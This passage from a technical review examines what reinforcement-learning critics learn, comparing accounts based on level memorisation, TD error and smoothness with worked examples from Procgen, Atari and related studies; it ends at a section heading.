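The best action in both levels is to move right, so the actor does not need to tell them apart. The critic does, and because the goal is off the screen, only the background distinguishes them. If both levels are equally common, a critic that ignores the background can do no better than predict the average value, 9.64, which is off by about 0.125 in each level, while one that uses the background can predict both values exactly. Raileanu and Fergus found that an agent trained on 200 levels predicted a higher value for the shorter level.

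They then compared agents trained on different numbers of levels. In example levels from four games, the value predicted by an agent trained on 200 levels rose almost in a straight line during the episode, as the true value does, but the value predicted by an agent trained on 10,000 levels did not. In *Ninja* and two other games, the predictions for 200 opening screens generally became more alike as the number of training levels increased. In most Procgen games, agents trained on more levels predicted value less accurately during training but scored better on new levels.

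However, some of the inaccuracy may come from less practice on each level, so less accurate predictions are not always a sign of better features. Each agent had 25 million training steps in total, which is 125,000 steps per level for 200 levels but only 2,500 per level for 10,000.

### Separating the critic from the actor

In a shared network, a critic that memorises levels can damage the actor's features. Raileanu and Fergus therefore gave the critic its own network and trained the actor's network to predict the advantage, which depends less than the value on how much of the level remains. Their method scored 62% higher on average than ordinary PPO on new Procgen levels. When they trained the actor's network to predict value instead, still with a separate critic network, the method did worse on new levels in the four games they highlighted. This is good evidence that learning to predict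 value can add level-specific information to features.

They also tested reliance on the background directly. They took 1,000 screens from 20 training levels of each of three games, redrew each screen with 10 other backgrounds, and measured how much the features and outputs changed. The new method's features changed less than those of PPO when both had trained on 200 levels. In some cases, PPO trained on 10,000 levels was even less sensitive, as the diversity view predicts. The comparison used plain distances between feature vectors, so differences in feature scale may have affected the results.

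The mutual-information measurements by Garcin and colleagues show how differently the two networks treat level identity. Compared with the features of a shared network, those of a separate actor carried 20% less information about the current training level, whereas those of a separate critic carried more. The researchers also calculated what fraction of the information available in the agent's observations the features retained:

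| PPO features | Information about the level | Information about value |
|---|---|---|
| Shared network | 65% | 89% |
| Separate actor | 52% | 90% |
| Separate critic | 88% | 94% |

The amount of value information retained hardly differed, but the critic kept far more information about the level than the actor did.

Garcin and colleagues explain this by dividing the value information into two parts:

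I(Z; V) = I(Z; V | L) + [I(Z; L) − I(Z; L | V)]

Here I is mutual information, Z is the features, V is the return the agent collects and L is the level. The first term is information about value that is useful within a level, such as how close a visible goal is. The bracket is information that comes from recognising the level. In the two *Ninja* openings, all the information a background-colour feature carries about value falls in the bracket, because the colour never varies within either level. Training the critic to predict value can increase either part.

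For the actor, recognising levels is a risk, and the researchers give an upper limit on how large it can be. If values lie between −D/2 and D/2 and there are n training levels, then

average return on training levels − average return on all levels ≤ √(2D² × I(Zₐ; L)/n)

where Zₐ is the actor's features. Suppose values are at most 10, so D is 20, and the features identify every level perfectly, so I(Zₐ; L) is the natural logarithm of n. The limit is then 4.6 for 200 levels and 0.86 for 10,000. Variety reduces the possible damage even if the network memorises every level. The formula doesn't include the critic's features, so a separate critic can recognise levels without raising this limit.

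These measurements do not show that the critic relied on scenery, because a level's layout also identifies the level and does affect its value. The training schedules also differed. The separate critic made nine passes over each batch of data and the shared network made three, and extra passes might encourage memorisation. All the Procgen agents trained on 200 levels, so the comparison is between architectures, not amounts of variety.

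In another measurement, a separate critic's features carried 324% more information than a shared network's about whether two states were consecutive, which also fits the transition view. Level identity is extremely smooth because it stays the same throughout an episode, so a learner that favours smooth components would also tend to represent it.

### More levels without more training

A result by Moon, Lee and Song (2022), in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, seems at first to contradict the diversity hypothesis. They found signs that a value network memorises more, not less, as the number of training levels rises towards 200. Their measure was stiffness, which compares the gradients of the value loss for two states s and s′:

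stiffness = g(s)·g(s′) / (‖g(s)‖ ‖g(s′)‖)

Stiffness is 1 if training on two states changes the network's weights in exactly the same direction, 0 if the directions are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. On four Procgen games, average stiffness fell as the researchers added levels. They concluded that the network was learning states separately instead of learning features that applied to many states. With a fixed number of training steps, more levels mean fewer examples of each, which could explain the drop.

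Stiffness can also be low because the critic fails to tell levels apart. The gradient g(s) is the prediction error at s multiplied by the gradient of V(s). If a critic ignores the background and predicts 9.64 for both *Ninja* openings, the two gradients of V are almost the same, but one prediction is too low and the other too high, so the stiffness is close to −1. This critic has not memorised anything. Adding levels with similar openings and different lengths would produce more of these opposing gradients, so a fall in stiffness does not by itself show memorisation.

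Even if Moon and colleagues are right about memorisation, their result covers at most 200 levels. In the *CoinRun* experiment, the features did not improve until between 1,000 and 3,000 levels. A moderate increase in variety might make a value network's task harder without making memorisation impractical, and only a much larger increase would favour general features.

The amount of varied data in each update also seems to matter. Moon and colleagues trained the critic less often but on more data each time, and stiffness increased even though the number of levels stayed the same. Garcin and colleagues varied the size of the batches that an actor's network used to learn to predict value. Larger batches increased the value information in its features and improved its scores, while information about the level increased mainly because of the extra updates. Two agents trained on the same 200 levels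 can therefore learn different features, depending on how the algorithm presents the data.

### What this means for the temporal-difference account

The features of the network trained on 100 levels of *CoinRun* count against the simple version of the TD-error account, in which TD error concentrates features where the reward changes. The game's only reward is the coin at the end of each level, so on that account the critic should mainly represent the coin. The network instead had features for background objects throughout the level, including far from the coin.

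Defenders of this view reasonably reply that TD errors spread backwards from the coin during training, and that the background predicts how long the agent must wait. Suppose the coin is worth 1, the discount factor is 0.999, and a network predicts 0.95 everywhere. The TD error is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 at the coin and 0.999 × 0.95 − 0.95, or about −0.001, at every other step. The first correction raises the value near the coin, and the scenery there is one of the inputs the network can use to produce the increase. Later corrections do the same for scenery further back. This process should therefore produce features for distant background objects when those objects are reliable cues.

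The features for enemies and buzzsaws also fit a revised version of the account. Touching a buzzsaw gives no reward or penalty, but it ends the episode. If the predicted value was 0.95, the TD error is 0 − 0.95 = −0.95, far larger in magnitude than the error at the coin. Large errors therefore occur where the expected return suddenly changes, even if the reward does not.

But the reply does not explain why the features change with the number of levels. The networks trained on 100 and 100,000 levels had the same kind of reward and the same update rule, but differed in how often a background cue gave the wrong prediction. When similar scenery appears 20 steps from the coin in one level and 200 in another, predicting from the scenery produces errors that training can reduce by using other cues. Variety therefore affects the features by determining which cues keep producing prediction errors.

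Raileanu and Fergus define a Monte Carlo target for their separate critic: the full discounted return collected after each step. After training on 200 levels, that critic still predicted values that rose almost linearly during an episode, as PPO's did. If this linear rise comes from memorising levels, a critic can learn to depend on level identity without bootstrapping.

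## Whether abrupt or gradual changes in value are learned first

Under the TD-error account, a network should learn first about places where it collects unexpected rewards, while the theorems about transitions describe features that settle on smooth patterns. Both could be right if they apply to different stages of training. Lyle and colleagues argue that TD learning fits the abrupt parts of a value function first, and that networks generalise less well as a result. They proved the first claim for a table of values, but their evidence for the second comes mainly from experiments with networks.

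### A different speed for each component

Suppose the policy is fixed and the agent stores its values in a table. Let V be the list of predictions, and let e be the list of errors, predicted value minus true value. The average TD errors are δ = r + γPV − V, where P is the transition matrix. For the true values this expression is zero, by the Bellman equation. Subtracting one from the other gives δ = −(I − γP)e, where I is the identity matrix. Many small updates move the table in the direction of δ, so

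de/dt = −(I − γP)e

with one unit of time equal to 1/α updates per state. Now write e as a weighted sum of the eigenvectors of P, e = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … Multiplying vᵢ by P only multiplies it by its eigenvalue μᵢ, so each weight changes independently of the others:

cᵢ(t) = cᵢ(0) × exp(−(1 − γμᵢ)t)

With γ = 0.99, the results are:

| Eigenvalue μ | Decay rate, 1 − γμ | Time to halve the error | Weight in the squared TD error, (1 − γμ)² |
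|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smoothest) | 0.01 | 69 | 0.0001 |
| 0.71 | 0.30 | 2.3 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.69 | 1 |
| −0.71 | 1.70 | 0.41 | 2.89 |
| −1 (roughest) | 1.99 | 0.35 | 3.96 |

A pattern with an eigenvalue of −1 changes sign at every step, as can happen when an agent moves back and forth between two squares. An error in this pattern shrinks 199 times as fast as an error in the overall level of the predictions.

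Compared with Monte Carlo training, where every rate is 1, one-step TD learning speeds up the roughest component by a factor of less than two and slows down the smoothest by a factor of 100, so it mainly delays learning of the smooth parts. Blended targets shorten this delay. With γ = 0.999 and λ = 0.95, the roughest error shrinks about 52 times as fast as the smoothest, compared with 1,999 times under one-step TD.

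### The weight of each component in the TD error

The last column of the table comes from the squared length of δ. Substituting the eigenvectors into δ = −(I − γP)e gives

‖δ‖² = ‖ Σ (1 − γμᵢ)cᵢvᵢ ‖²

If the eigenvectors have length 1 and are orthogonal (at right angles), the cross terms vanish and this becomes Σ (1 − γμᵢ)²cᵢ². With γ = 0.99, an error in the roughest pattern adds about 39,600 times as much to the squared TD error as an error of the same size in the smoothest. Lyle and colleagues see this as an incentive to fit the abrupt parts early. The error in the roughest pattern still shrinks only 199 times as fast, because the semi-gradient update moves predictions by δ itself rather than following the gradient of δ².

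When the eigenvectors are not orthogonal, the squared TD error can exceed the sum, although Lyle and colleagues state that the sum is an upper limit. If two eigenvectors of length 1 are nearly parallel, and both have a weighted error of 1, the squared length of their sum is close to 4, but the limit would be 2. The limit can also fail at larger angles. Suppose an agent on square A moves to B half the time and never leaves B. The eigenvectors are (0.71, 0.71) and (1, 0), which are 45 degrees apart, and the same weighted errors give a squared length of 3.41. The decay formula still holds in such games, but as *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* points out, the weights cᵢ are harder to interpret because they no longer measure how much of the error lies in each direction.

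### What the predictions look like along the way

A decay rate is the fraction of an error that disappears per unit of time, so a lower rate for the smooth parts of the value function does not mean that they start growing later. If every prediction starts at zero, the TD errors initially equal the rewards, so the predictions first grow in the shape of the reward function. The smooth components take longer to learn because they are larger in the value function than in the reward function.

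The four-square game in which the agent wanders left and right shows this clearly. Each step from D earns 1, other steps earn nothing, and γ is 0.9:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 1.53 | 1.87 | 2.63 | 3.97 |
| TD, after 1 unit of time | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.79 |
| TD, after 10 units | 0.64 | 0.96 | 1.70 | 3.02 |
| Shortfall after 10 units | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
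| Monte Carlo, after 1 unit | 0.97 | 1.18 | 1.66 | 2.51 |

After one unit of time, the TD predictions look much like the rewards. After ten units, the differences between squares are nearly right, but every prediction is about 0.9 too low. Each Monte Carlo prediction is 63% of its true value after one unit, so the proportions are already right.

Lyle and colleagues found the same order in a simulation of *MountainCar*, a task in which a weak car must build up speed to climb a hill. They divided the car's positions and speeds into a grid, ran TD updates on a table, and compared 25 of the smoothest eigenvectors with 25 that had negative eigenvalues. The error along the eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues shrank faster. The true value function was mostly smooth, but its sharp edge required some of the rough components.

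### Abrupt along the agent's path, not across the screen

In this theory, a value function is abrupt if it changes sharply from one state to the next along the agent's path. Lyle and colleagues measure this by summing |V(x) − E V(x′)| over all states, where E V(x′) is the average value of the next state. For an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ, the total is 1 − μ times the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Because the measure uses an average, a function can count as smooth even if its value changes at every step. For example, if an agent moves at random along a line and each state's value equals its position, every step changes the value by 1, but steps up and down cancel out in the average except at the ends.

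Smoothness here depends on which states follow one another, not on whether their screens look alike. When a character walks through a door to a new level, the picture may change completely, though the two states are one step apart. Lyle and colleagues expect smoothness along transitions and smoothness in the input to agree in most cases of interest.

Walls are an exception. If an agent never passes between two rooms, the pattern that is +1 in one room and −1 in the other has an eigenvalue of 1, so a TD learner corrects errors in it as slowly as errors in the overall level. Yet the pattern changes abruptly at the wall, where two almost identical positions have opposite values. This fits the finding by Penedones and colleagues that TD training leaked value from one room into another. A network may therefore learn a sharp change in value early at a coin but very late at a wall.

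### The network's own preference for smooth functions

Neural networks usually learn functions that vary gradually with the input before they learn finer detail, and this works against the order found in tables. Lyle and colleagues study the conflict with a kernel, K, a matrix that records how much an update at each state changes the prediction at every other state. The errors then follow

de/dt = −K(I − γP)e

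The decay rates of this equation have no simple formula in general. But if K and P have the same eigenvectors, each component decays at the rate κᵢ(1 − γμᵢ), where κᵢ and μᵢ are the corresponding eigenvalues of K and P. The order of learning then depends on the product of the network's preference, κᵢ, and the TD factor, 1 − γμᵢ.

Suppose κ is 1 for the roughest pattern and larger for the smoothest, with γ = 0.99 and eigenvalues of −1 and 1:

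| κ for the smoothest pattern | Monte Carlo rates, smoothest and roughest | TD rates, smoothest and roughest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a table) | 1 and 1 | 0.01 and 1.99 |
| 100 | 100 and 1 | 1 and 1.99 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 and 1 | 10 and 1.99 |

Bootstrapping always reduces the advantage of the smooth pattern, but a network biased strongly enough toward smooth patterns still learns it first. The theorem about tabular value functions therefore does not prove that a deep network learns abrupt changes first.

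Lyle and colleagues also conclude that a kernel favouring smooth functions can extend the smooth parts of a value function to new states, but that TD targets contain little of those parts until late in training. They simulated a random walk on a randomly generated graph and built a kernel from its 20 smoothest eigenvectors. Adding more training states improved predictions for the remaining states when they fitted the true value function, but not when they fitted only its 20 roughest components. The kernel also had too little to generalise from when the targets covered only a few steps ahead. The result for rough components follows almost directly from the design, because the kernel could represent only smooth patterns. The simulation illustrates the proposed mechanism but is not evidence that deep networks behave this way.

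Strong interference can also make TD learning unstable. In another simulation, an agent moved around a ring of 50 states but trained on only 40 of them. The target for the last of these 40 depended on the value of an untrained state, which changed only through interference. With γ = 0.99 and a kernel that spread updates widely, the TD predictions diverged, although Monte Carlo predictions with the same kernel did not. With a very narrow kernel, TD learning was stable and fitted the training states, but it predicted zero everywhere else. A network that treats states separately may therefore be more stable but generalise less.

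### How abrupt targets might reduce interference

The kernel stays fixed in these calculations, whereas a real network changes its features and so changes its own interference. To study this, Lyle and colleagues calculated how a training step of size α differs from perfectly continuous training. Let g be the gradient of half the squared TD error, treating the target as a constant. The main correction acts like an extra penalty of

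(α/4) × ‖g‖²

together with a term for the movement of the targets, which partly offsets the penalty along smooth components. The 2022 paper omits the minus sign that makes the correction a penalty, and *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* restores it.

The penalty favours weights at which a slightly wrong step does little damage. Lyle and colleagues argue that if early targets change abruptly between states, a network can achieve this only by reducing interference between updates for different states. They do not prove this, and the thesis acknowledges that the effect on interference is hard to calculate because it depends on the network's second derivatives.

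A penalty on the combined gradient of two states could increase interference between them if their TD errors are opposite. Suppose the errors are δ and −δ, and the gradients of the states' predictions are g₁ and g₂. The combined gradient then has length |δ| × ‖g₁ − g₂‖, which is zero when g₁ = g₂. The two states interfere completely in that case. The calculation is different when training uses one state at a time, because the penalty then applies to each gradient separately.

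More direct evidence shows that abrupt targets can have a lasting effect on a network. Lyle and colleagues first trained networks on rapidly oscillating functions and then on a value function. The networks fitted the value function at the training states but made strange predictions between them. However, the oscillating functions were sine waves, and real TD targets may be less extreme.

### Update rank on Atari and Procgen

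To measure interference in trained agents, Lyle and colleagues sampled each agent's past transitions. For each sampled transition, they updated a copy of the network on that transition and recorded how the prediction changed at every sampled state. The results form a matrix with one row per update. The matrix's singular values measure how strongly it acts in different directions, and the update rank is the number of singular values that exceed 10% of the largest.

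For two states, the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) has an update rank of 2, because each update affects only its own state. The matrix with rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1) has singular values of 1.9 and 0.1, so its update rank is 1.

On Atari games with frequent rewards, deep Q-networks started with a low update rank, which rose considerably within 5 million frames. Their update matrices came to resemble those of a table, with the largest changes on or near the diagonal. Agents that received no reward kept a low update rank. The results were similar for C51, which predicts a distribution of returns instead of only the average.

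The contrast fits the theory, since without reward there are no abrupt changes in value to learn. But the agents also differed in what they learned to do and which states they visited, and an agent without reward may stop changing its features.

Another weakness of the measure is that the rank depends on how the TD errors are distributed, because with plain gradient descent each row of the matrix is proportional to the TD error for that transition. In the four-square corridor, a table that learns by TD has an error on one square in the first episode, two in the second and three in the third. Its update rank rises from 1 to 3, although the squares never interfere with each other. Some of the rise on Atari could likewise come from errors spreading to more states.

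Lyle and colleagues also compared PPO agents whose actor and critic share hidden layers with agents whose actor and critic have separate networks. They trained both on 10 levels of each Procgen game, with four runs. Early in training, the separate critic had the highest update rank in every game. Removing the critic's gradients from the actor's network also greatly lowered the actor's early update rank in several games, including *Bigfish*, *Heist* and *Miner*. Later, the actors' update rank sometimes overtook the critic's.

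These results support the view that learning to predict value makes a network treat states more separately than learning to act does. They are weaker evidence about bootstrapping. Lyle and colleagues describe the separate critic as learning only from TD gradients, but Raileanu and Fergus, who introduced the method, define the critic's target as the full return. The researchers also measured changes in action probabilities for the actors and changes in predicted value for the critics, which are not directly comparable.

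### Retraining on fixed targets

If early TD targets harm a network's ability to generalise, a new network trained on the first network's final predictions should generalise better. Lyle and colleagues tested this by distillation, which trains a new network (the student) to copy the outputs of a trained one (the teacher). On Atari, the students learned from the teacher's stored experience, with some copying its action values and others its choice of action.

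Both kinds of student changed their actions less often than the teacher when the researchers added noise to the screen or blended two screens. Students that copied actions were the most robust and matched or nearly matched the teacher's score in three of four games. On Procgen, copying a PPO agent's policy improved scores on new levels in five games, including *Bigfish* and *Bossfight*, and had less effect in others. According to the thesis, the gains were not significant when new tasks differed too much from the training levels.

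Distillation removes bootstrapping, but it also gives the student fixed targets and experience from a competent teacher. Any of these changes could explain the improvement. The students' update ranks began well below the teacher's but rose during training, even when a student was copying fixed values, so a rising update rank is not unique to TD learning. Students that learned advantages had a much lower update rank than those that learned action values, which suggests that what a network predicts also affects its update rank.

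### Interference between neighbouring states

Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, compared interference under TD and other kinds of training more directly. They measured interference between states x and y by the product of gradients ∇V(x)·∇V(y), which is positive if raising the prediction at x also raises it at y. Whether this helps depends on the signs of the errors, since the effect on the loss is proportional to

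δ(x) × δ(y) × ∇V(x)·∇V(y)

Their example has no rewards and γ = 1. If the predictions for successive states are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, the TD errors are all +1, so an update that raises one prediction and its neighbours improves them all. If the predictions are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, the errors alternate between +1 and −1, and the same update makes the neighbours worse because they need to be lowered. This alternating pattern is the kind a table corrects fastest. A network with strong interference cannot correct it as quickly unless its features learn to separate neighbouring states.

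In a set of deep Q-networks trained on *Ms. Pac-Man*, those with strong interference and frequent changes in the sign of the error scored much worse. Interference and the frequency of sign changes were also correlated, at 0.71. These results support the idea that alternating errors make interference harmful, but they don't show that alternating errors cause networks to reduce interference.

Bengio and colleagues then updated networks on one Atari state and measured how the TD loss changed on states up to 30 steps before and after it, using three games and ten runs per game. When the targets were actual returns or the values of a trained agent, the update usually reduced the loss on states within about 10 steps. With Q-learning targets, the benefit was more than ten times smaller and faded faster. Part of this gap may be due to smaller errors, because a bootstrapped target starts close to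 the network's own predictions.

They came closest to isolating bootstrapping in an experiment that varied λ on recorded games of *Ms. Pac-Man*. Stiffness between neighbouring states (the alignment of their loss gradients) increased as λ approached 1 and the targets approached Monte Carlo returns. But stiffness also depends on the signs of the errors. Neighbouring states share most of their future rewards, so their Monte Carlo errors usually have the same sign. The gradients could therefore align more as λ increased even if the features were the same at every λ.

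To test generalisation, the researchers trained agents to uncover parts of a hidden image and classify it. Among TD agents with enough training data, networks with less interference tended to have a larger gap between training and test performance. Image classifiers showed the opposite pattern. However, some networks that predicted numbers behaved like the TD agents, so part of the contrast may come from predicting numbers instead of classes. When the researchers combined the results for all amounts of training data, the relation for TD agents was too weak to show a clear trend. They could not fully explain why TD learning has this effect.

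### Bootstrapping or moving targets

A bootstrapped target changes during training because the network's predictions change and, in most agents, because the policy being evaluated changes too. In *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?*, Agrawalla, Nauman and Kumar (2026) provide a comparison that helps separate these effects, although they designed it to study a new kind of critic.

A flow-matching critic starts from a random number and turns it into a value through several small adjustments, which the network learns to make. An ordinary critic produces the value in a single pass. The researchers trained flow-matching critics on recorded data for simulated robot tasks, with three kinds of target:

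| Target | Bootstrapped? | Policy that the values describe |
|---|---|---|
| TD | Yes | The agent's current policy, which keeps changing |
| SARSA | Yes | The fixed policy that produced the data |
| Monte Carlo | No | The fixed policy that produced the data |

Agrawalla and colleagues measured the length of the feature vector in the second-to-last hidden layer. It fell fastest with the TD target. SARSA and Monte Carlo targets produced similar trends, which resembled those of an ordinary critic trained by TD. If bootstrapping alone were responsible, the SARSA critics should have resembled those trained on the TD target. They instead attribute the difference to targets that keep moving as the policy changes.

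This is the most direct comparison of the three targets, and it suggests that not every effect of TD training comes from bootstrapping. But it uses an unusual type of critic, and its measure, the length of the feature vectors, is crude because two networks can have feature vectors of the same length and depend on entirely different inputs.

A second experiment tested how long features need to keep changing. After 500,000 training steps, the researchers froze every layer except the last two and continued TD training. Success rates collapsed in almost every task for agents with ordinary critics, whereas agents with flow-matching critics mostly performed as well as before. Success rates also collapsed when ordinary critics used other architectures, including a transformer. The features an ordinary critic has learned by the middle of training are evidently not enough for the values it has to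 predict later.

### How far the two theories fit together

With a fixed policy, real eigenvalues and values stored in a table, the two theories are fully consistent. The TD errors initially have the same shape as the rewards. Their rough components disappear sooner than their smooth ones, so the remaining error becomes steadily smoother. *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* illustrates this with a two-state game. The predictions first approach a line along which both values change equally, then move along it to the true values.

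The same reasoning applies to the idealised network where each state has its own features and the head stays fixed, because the features' total movement depends only on the summed errors. In the wandering game with γ = 0.9, the constant component of the TD error starts at 0.5 and adds up to 5, while the roughest component starts at 0.27 in magnitude and adds up to 0.17. The features therefore respond to the reward first, but in the end most of their movement is smooth, as it is under Monte Carlo training.

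For deep networks, this reconciliation is plausible but unproved. The head changes during training, states share hidden weights, and the network's bias toward smooth functions may change the order in which abrupt and smooth errors are removed. The policy also keeps improving, and each improvement can create new abrupt errors before the agent has removed the old smooth ones, so there may never be a clear point at which the abrupt stage ends and the smooth stage begins.

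Even where the late errors are smooth, they need not produce features that generalise. A network that has learned to update each state separately could correct a smooth error by raising thousands of predictions one at a time. Lyle and colleagues expect something close to this, because they think early training has a lasting influence on how a network generalises. The freezing experiment of Agrawalla and colleagues shows that the hidden layers of ordinary critics still need to change in important ways halfway through training, so late errors could still shape the features. But the policy was changing at the same time, and the researchers did not measure whether those late errors were smooth.

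## What trained agents' value functions respond to

Update rank shows how separately a network treats its states, but not which parts of the screen it uses to tell them apart. To find that out, researchers have to either map which parts influence a trained agent's output or change what the agent sees. Several studies do this, although many of their maps cover the agent's choice of action rather than its predicted value.

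### Changing which ball earns a reward

If TD error ties features to rewards, then adding a reward to an object should make the features respond to it more. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, came close to testing this with three versions of *Pong*:

| Version | Ball 1 | Ball 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One ball | +1 if the opponent misses it, −1 if the agent misses it | None |
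| Distractor | Same | Moves like ball 1 but earns nothing |
| Two rewards | Same | +1 for each hit by the agent, −1 for each miss, and passes through the opponent's paddle |

The agents were trained with A2C, an actor-critic algorithm, and the actor and critic shared one network up to the last hidden layer. To measure what the agents responded to, layer-wise relevance propagation was applied to the policy output. This method divides the output among the neurons of the layer below, then divides each neuron's share in the same way, down to the pixels. The shares of the pixels in each object were then added up and averaged over a fixed set of 50 screens. The critic's head uses the same hidden layer with different weights, so the results describe features available to the critic, but not how much the predicted value depends on each one.

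Across 50 agents per version, ball 1 had the larger share in the distractor version and ball 2 did in the two-reward version. The separation between the two groups of agents was 0.97 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). In trials where an agent could reach only one of the balls, the 20 agents tested per version mostly went for the ball with the larger share. Retraining with the balls' colours swapped gave the same pattern.

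Rewards clearly influenced what these agents responded to, but this does not show that TD error specifically was the cause. In the two-reward version, every hit of ball 2 brings a reward, whereas ball 1 brings one only if the opponent misses, and the opponent's paddle always follows ball 1. Chasing ball 2 is therefore a good strategy, and the true value function depends heavily on ball 2's position. Training on Monte Carlo targets would also favor responding to it. Ball 2 also moves differently in the two versions, so they differ in more than the reward.

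None of the studies discussed here moves a reward while holding everything else fixed, or compares, state by state, the size of the TD error with how much the value changes when part of the screen is hidden. None of them therefore directly tests the most specific prediction of the TD-error account.

Agents in the distractor version still responded to ball 2, and sometimes played it, although it never produced any reward. This result fits the account poorly, but it probably arose because the balls looked alike. The training program converted each screen to greyscale, and under the usual formula the white ball has a brightness of 236 and the yellow ball 226, so a filter that detects one will probably detect the other.

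The order of learning is harder to interpret. The displayed scores had a large share of the relevance first, followed by the balls, the opponent's paddle and finally the agent's own paddle. The score changes when a reward arrives, so its large early share could reflect large TD errors at that moment. But an object's appearance can also give it a large share in an untrained network. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball, its share was already much higher before training began.

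### One game and four algorithms

The same researchers trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on *Breakout*. A2C and PPO have an actor and a critic, while DQN and QR-DQN, a variant of DQN that predicts a distribution of returns, choose actions by comparing action values. All the networks had the same hidden layers. By the end of training, the bricks accounted for about 60% of the relevance in the DQN and QR-DQN agents, but about 20% in the A2C and PPO agents.

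Changing the colour of the bricks confirmed the difference. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at some stages of training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks hardly affected any of them.

All four algorithms received the same rewards, so the location of the rewards cannot explain the difference. Part of the difference may come from which output the maps explain. The DQN and QR-DQN maps explain action values, which should depend on how many bricks remain, while the A2C and PPO maps explain the choice of action, which depends more on the ball and paddle. Greydanus and colleagues found the same contrast between critic and actor maps in a single agent. An A2C critic could respond strongly to the bricks without affecting the agent's play after training, because only the actor chooses the actions,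 so the recolouring test does not show that the critic's predictions survived.

A comparison within DQN avoids this problem. DQN trains on repeated samples from a replay buffer, a store of past experience. Beylier and colleagues varied the buffer's size from 100 to 1,000,000 transitions. The bricks' share of the relevance rose from about 25% with small buffers to about 60% with large ones, and agents with small buffers coped better with recoloured bricks. The reward, the update rule and the output were the same, so the mix of training situations must have affected which parts of the input the network used. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and each buffer size had only three agents.

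This need not contradict the diversity view, even though a larger buffer holds more varied experience. The bricks have the same colours in every game, so a larger buffer gives the network no examples that would make it less sensitive to colour. It does hold more varied brick layouts, which might make the bricks more useful for predicting returns.

### Maps of the predicted value

Two studies explain the value itself. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues, 2026) trained PPO agents whose actor and critic shared their hidden layers on Procgen games rendered at several resolutions. For *Starpilot*, a spaceship shooting game, the researchers calculated the gradients of the value and the policy with respect to each pixel. They scaled the gradients in each frame so that nearly all lay between 0 and 1, then counted the pixels with scaled gradients above 0.1.

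The policy's gradients became more concentrated at higher resolution in Impoola, an architecture that averages each feature over the whole image before passing it to the heads. The share of pixels above the threshold fell from about 28% at 64 by 64 pixels to about 18% at 112 by 112. The share hardly changed on new levels in the standard Impala architecture, which keeps a separate weight for each position. The value's gradients remained spread over much of the screen at every resolution in both architectures.

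A smaller share of an image can contain more pixels if the image is larger. For Impoola, 28% of the smaller image is about 1,150 pixels, while 18% of the larger one is about 2,260. With the larger image, the policy used a narrower region of the scene, shown in finer detail.

Trumpp and colleagues expected the value maps to be broad because value is an assessment of the whole scene. The agents' training may also explain the breadth, since they trained on only 200 levels, and Raileanu and Fergus found that a critic in that situation can use the background to recognise a level. The maps don't show which explanation is correct. The scaling also removes information about gradient strength, so a critic with weak, noisy gradients everywhere would produce a broad map too. Even so, nothing in the value maps suggests that the critic depended only on the parts of the screen where *Starpilot* gives rewards.

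The two maps were computed from the same features, so much of the difference between them must come from the heads. A broad value map therefore doesn't rule out individual features that respond specifically to an enemy or a projectile.

### Food, hunger and predicted value

In *A computational approach to visual ecology with deep reinforcement learning*, Sokoloski, Majnik and Berens (2024) mapped value in a simulated animal that searches a field for food. The animal has a satiety level between 0 and 100 that falls steadily, and the episode ends if it reaches 0. Each of ten kinds of object changes satiety by a fixed amount, from −25 for the worst poison to +50 for the best food. The reward at every frame is the current satiety.

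The researchers trained PPO agents and applied integrated gradients to the predicted value. In a version of the task where pictures of handwritten digits marked the different foods, the resulting attribution maps highlighted several food objects at once. The evidence consists of example images, with no score for how closely the maps matched the locations of the food.

They also tested how well two quantities predicted the network's value over 100,000 frames. One was current satiety, and the other was the number of frames until the agent next ate. The results depended on what information the network had:

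| Network | What predicted its value |
|---|---|
| No memory and no satiety reading | Time until the next food, but not satiety |
| No memory, with a satiety reading | Both together explained about three quarters of the variation |
| Memory, with or without a satiety reading | Both helped, but they left more of the variation unexplained |

Networks with memory could estimate satiety from what the agent had eaten, even without a satiety reading. Sokoloski and colleagues concluded that the networks' value functions also used information about the task that the two quantities did not capture.

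The value maps fit the TD-error account, since the reward jumps when the agent eats. But satiety also affects all future rewards. An agent with satiety 40 that eats food worth 30 starts receiving about 70 per frame, and the benefit lasts well after it eats. The true value therefore depends on both the nearby food and the current level of reward, so any accurate critic should respond to both.

The regression is also weaker evidence than occlusion would be about which inputs the value function responds to. The time until the next meal isn't shown on the screen, and it depends partly on where the agent goes next. It may predict the value well because both depend on how close the visible food is.

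### When two cues always appear together

As with the corridor's clock, TD error cannot separate cues that always appear together, such as the coin and the wall at the end of every ordinary *CoinRun* level. A small model shows what decides between them instead. Suppose the value is

V = a × coin + b × wall

where coin and wall are both 1 at the end of a level and both 0 everywhere else. Each update at the end of the level adds αδ to a and the same αδ to b. The difference a − b therefore never changes. If a starts at 0.3 and b at 0.1, and the correct value is 1, training ends with a = 0.6 and b = 0.4. The errors determined the total, but the starting weights determined how it was divided.

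A cue's appearance on the screen can also affect how much of the value it contributes. Suppose the network has one weight per pixel, all starting at zero, and the coin covers 4 pixels while the wall covers 64. If every pixel has the same brightness, all 68 weights grow at the same rate, so the wall ends up contributing 94% of the value. Convolutional networks are more complicated, and their design may favour one cue for other reasons.

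Experimenters demonstrated this kind of ambiguity by training an agent to reach a yellow gem in a maze, then giving it a choice between a yellow star and a red gem. It sometimes got stuck, but otherwise it almost always went to the star. Following shape would have earned the same rewards in training as following colour, so the rewards could not have determined which one the agent learned. This result is about the agent's behaviour, and its value function might have responded differently.

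### What happened to the value when the coin moved

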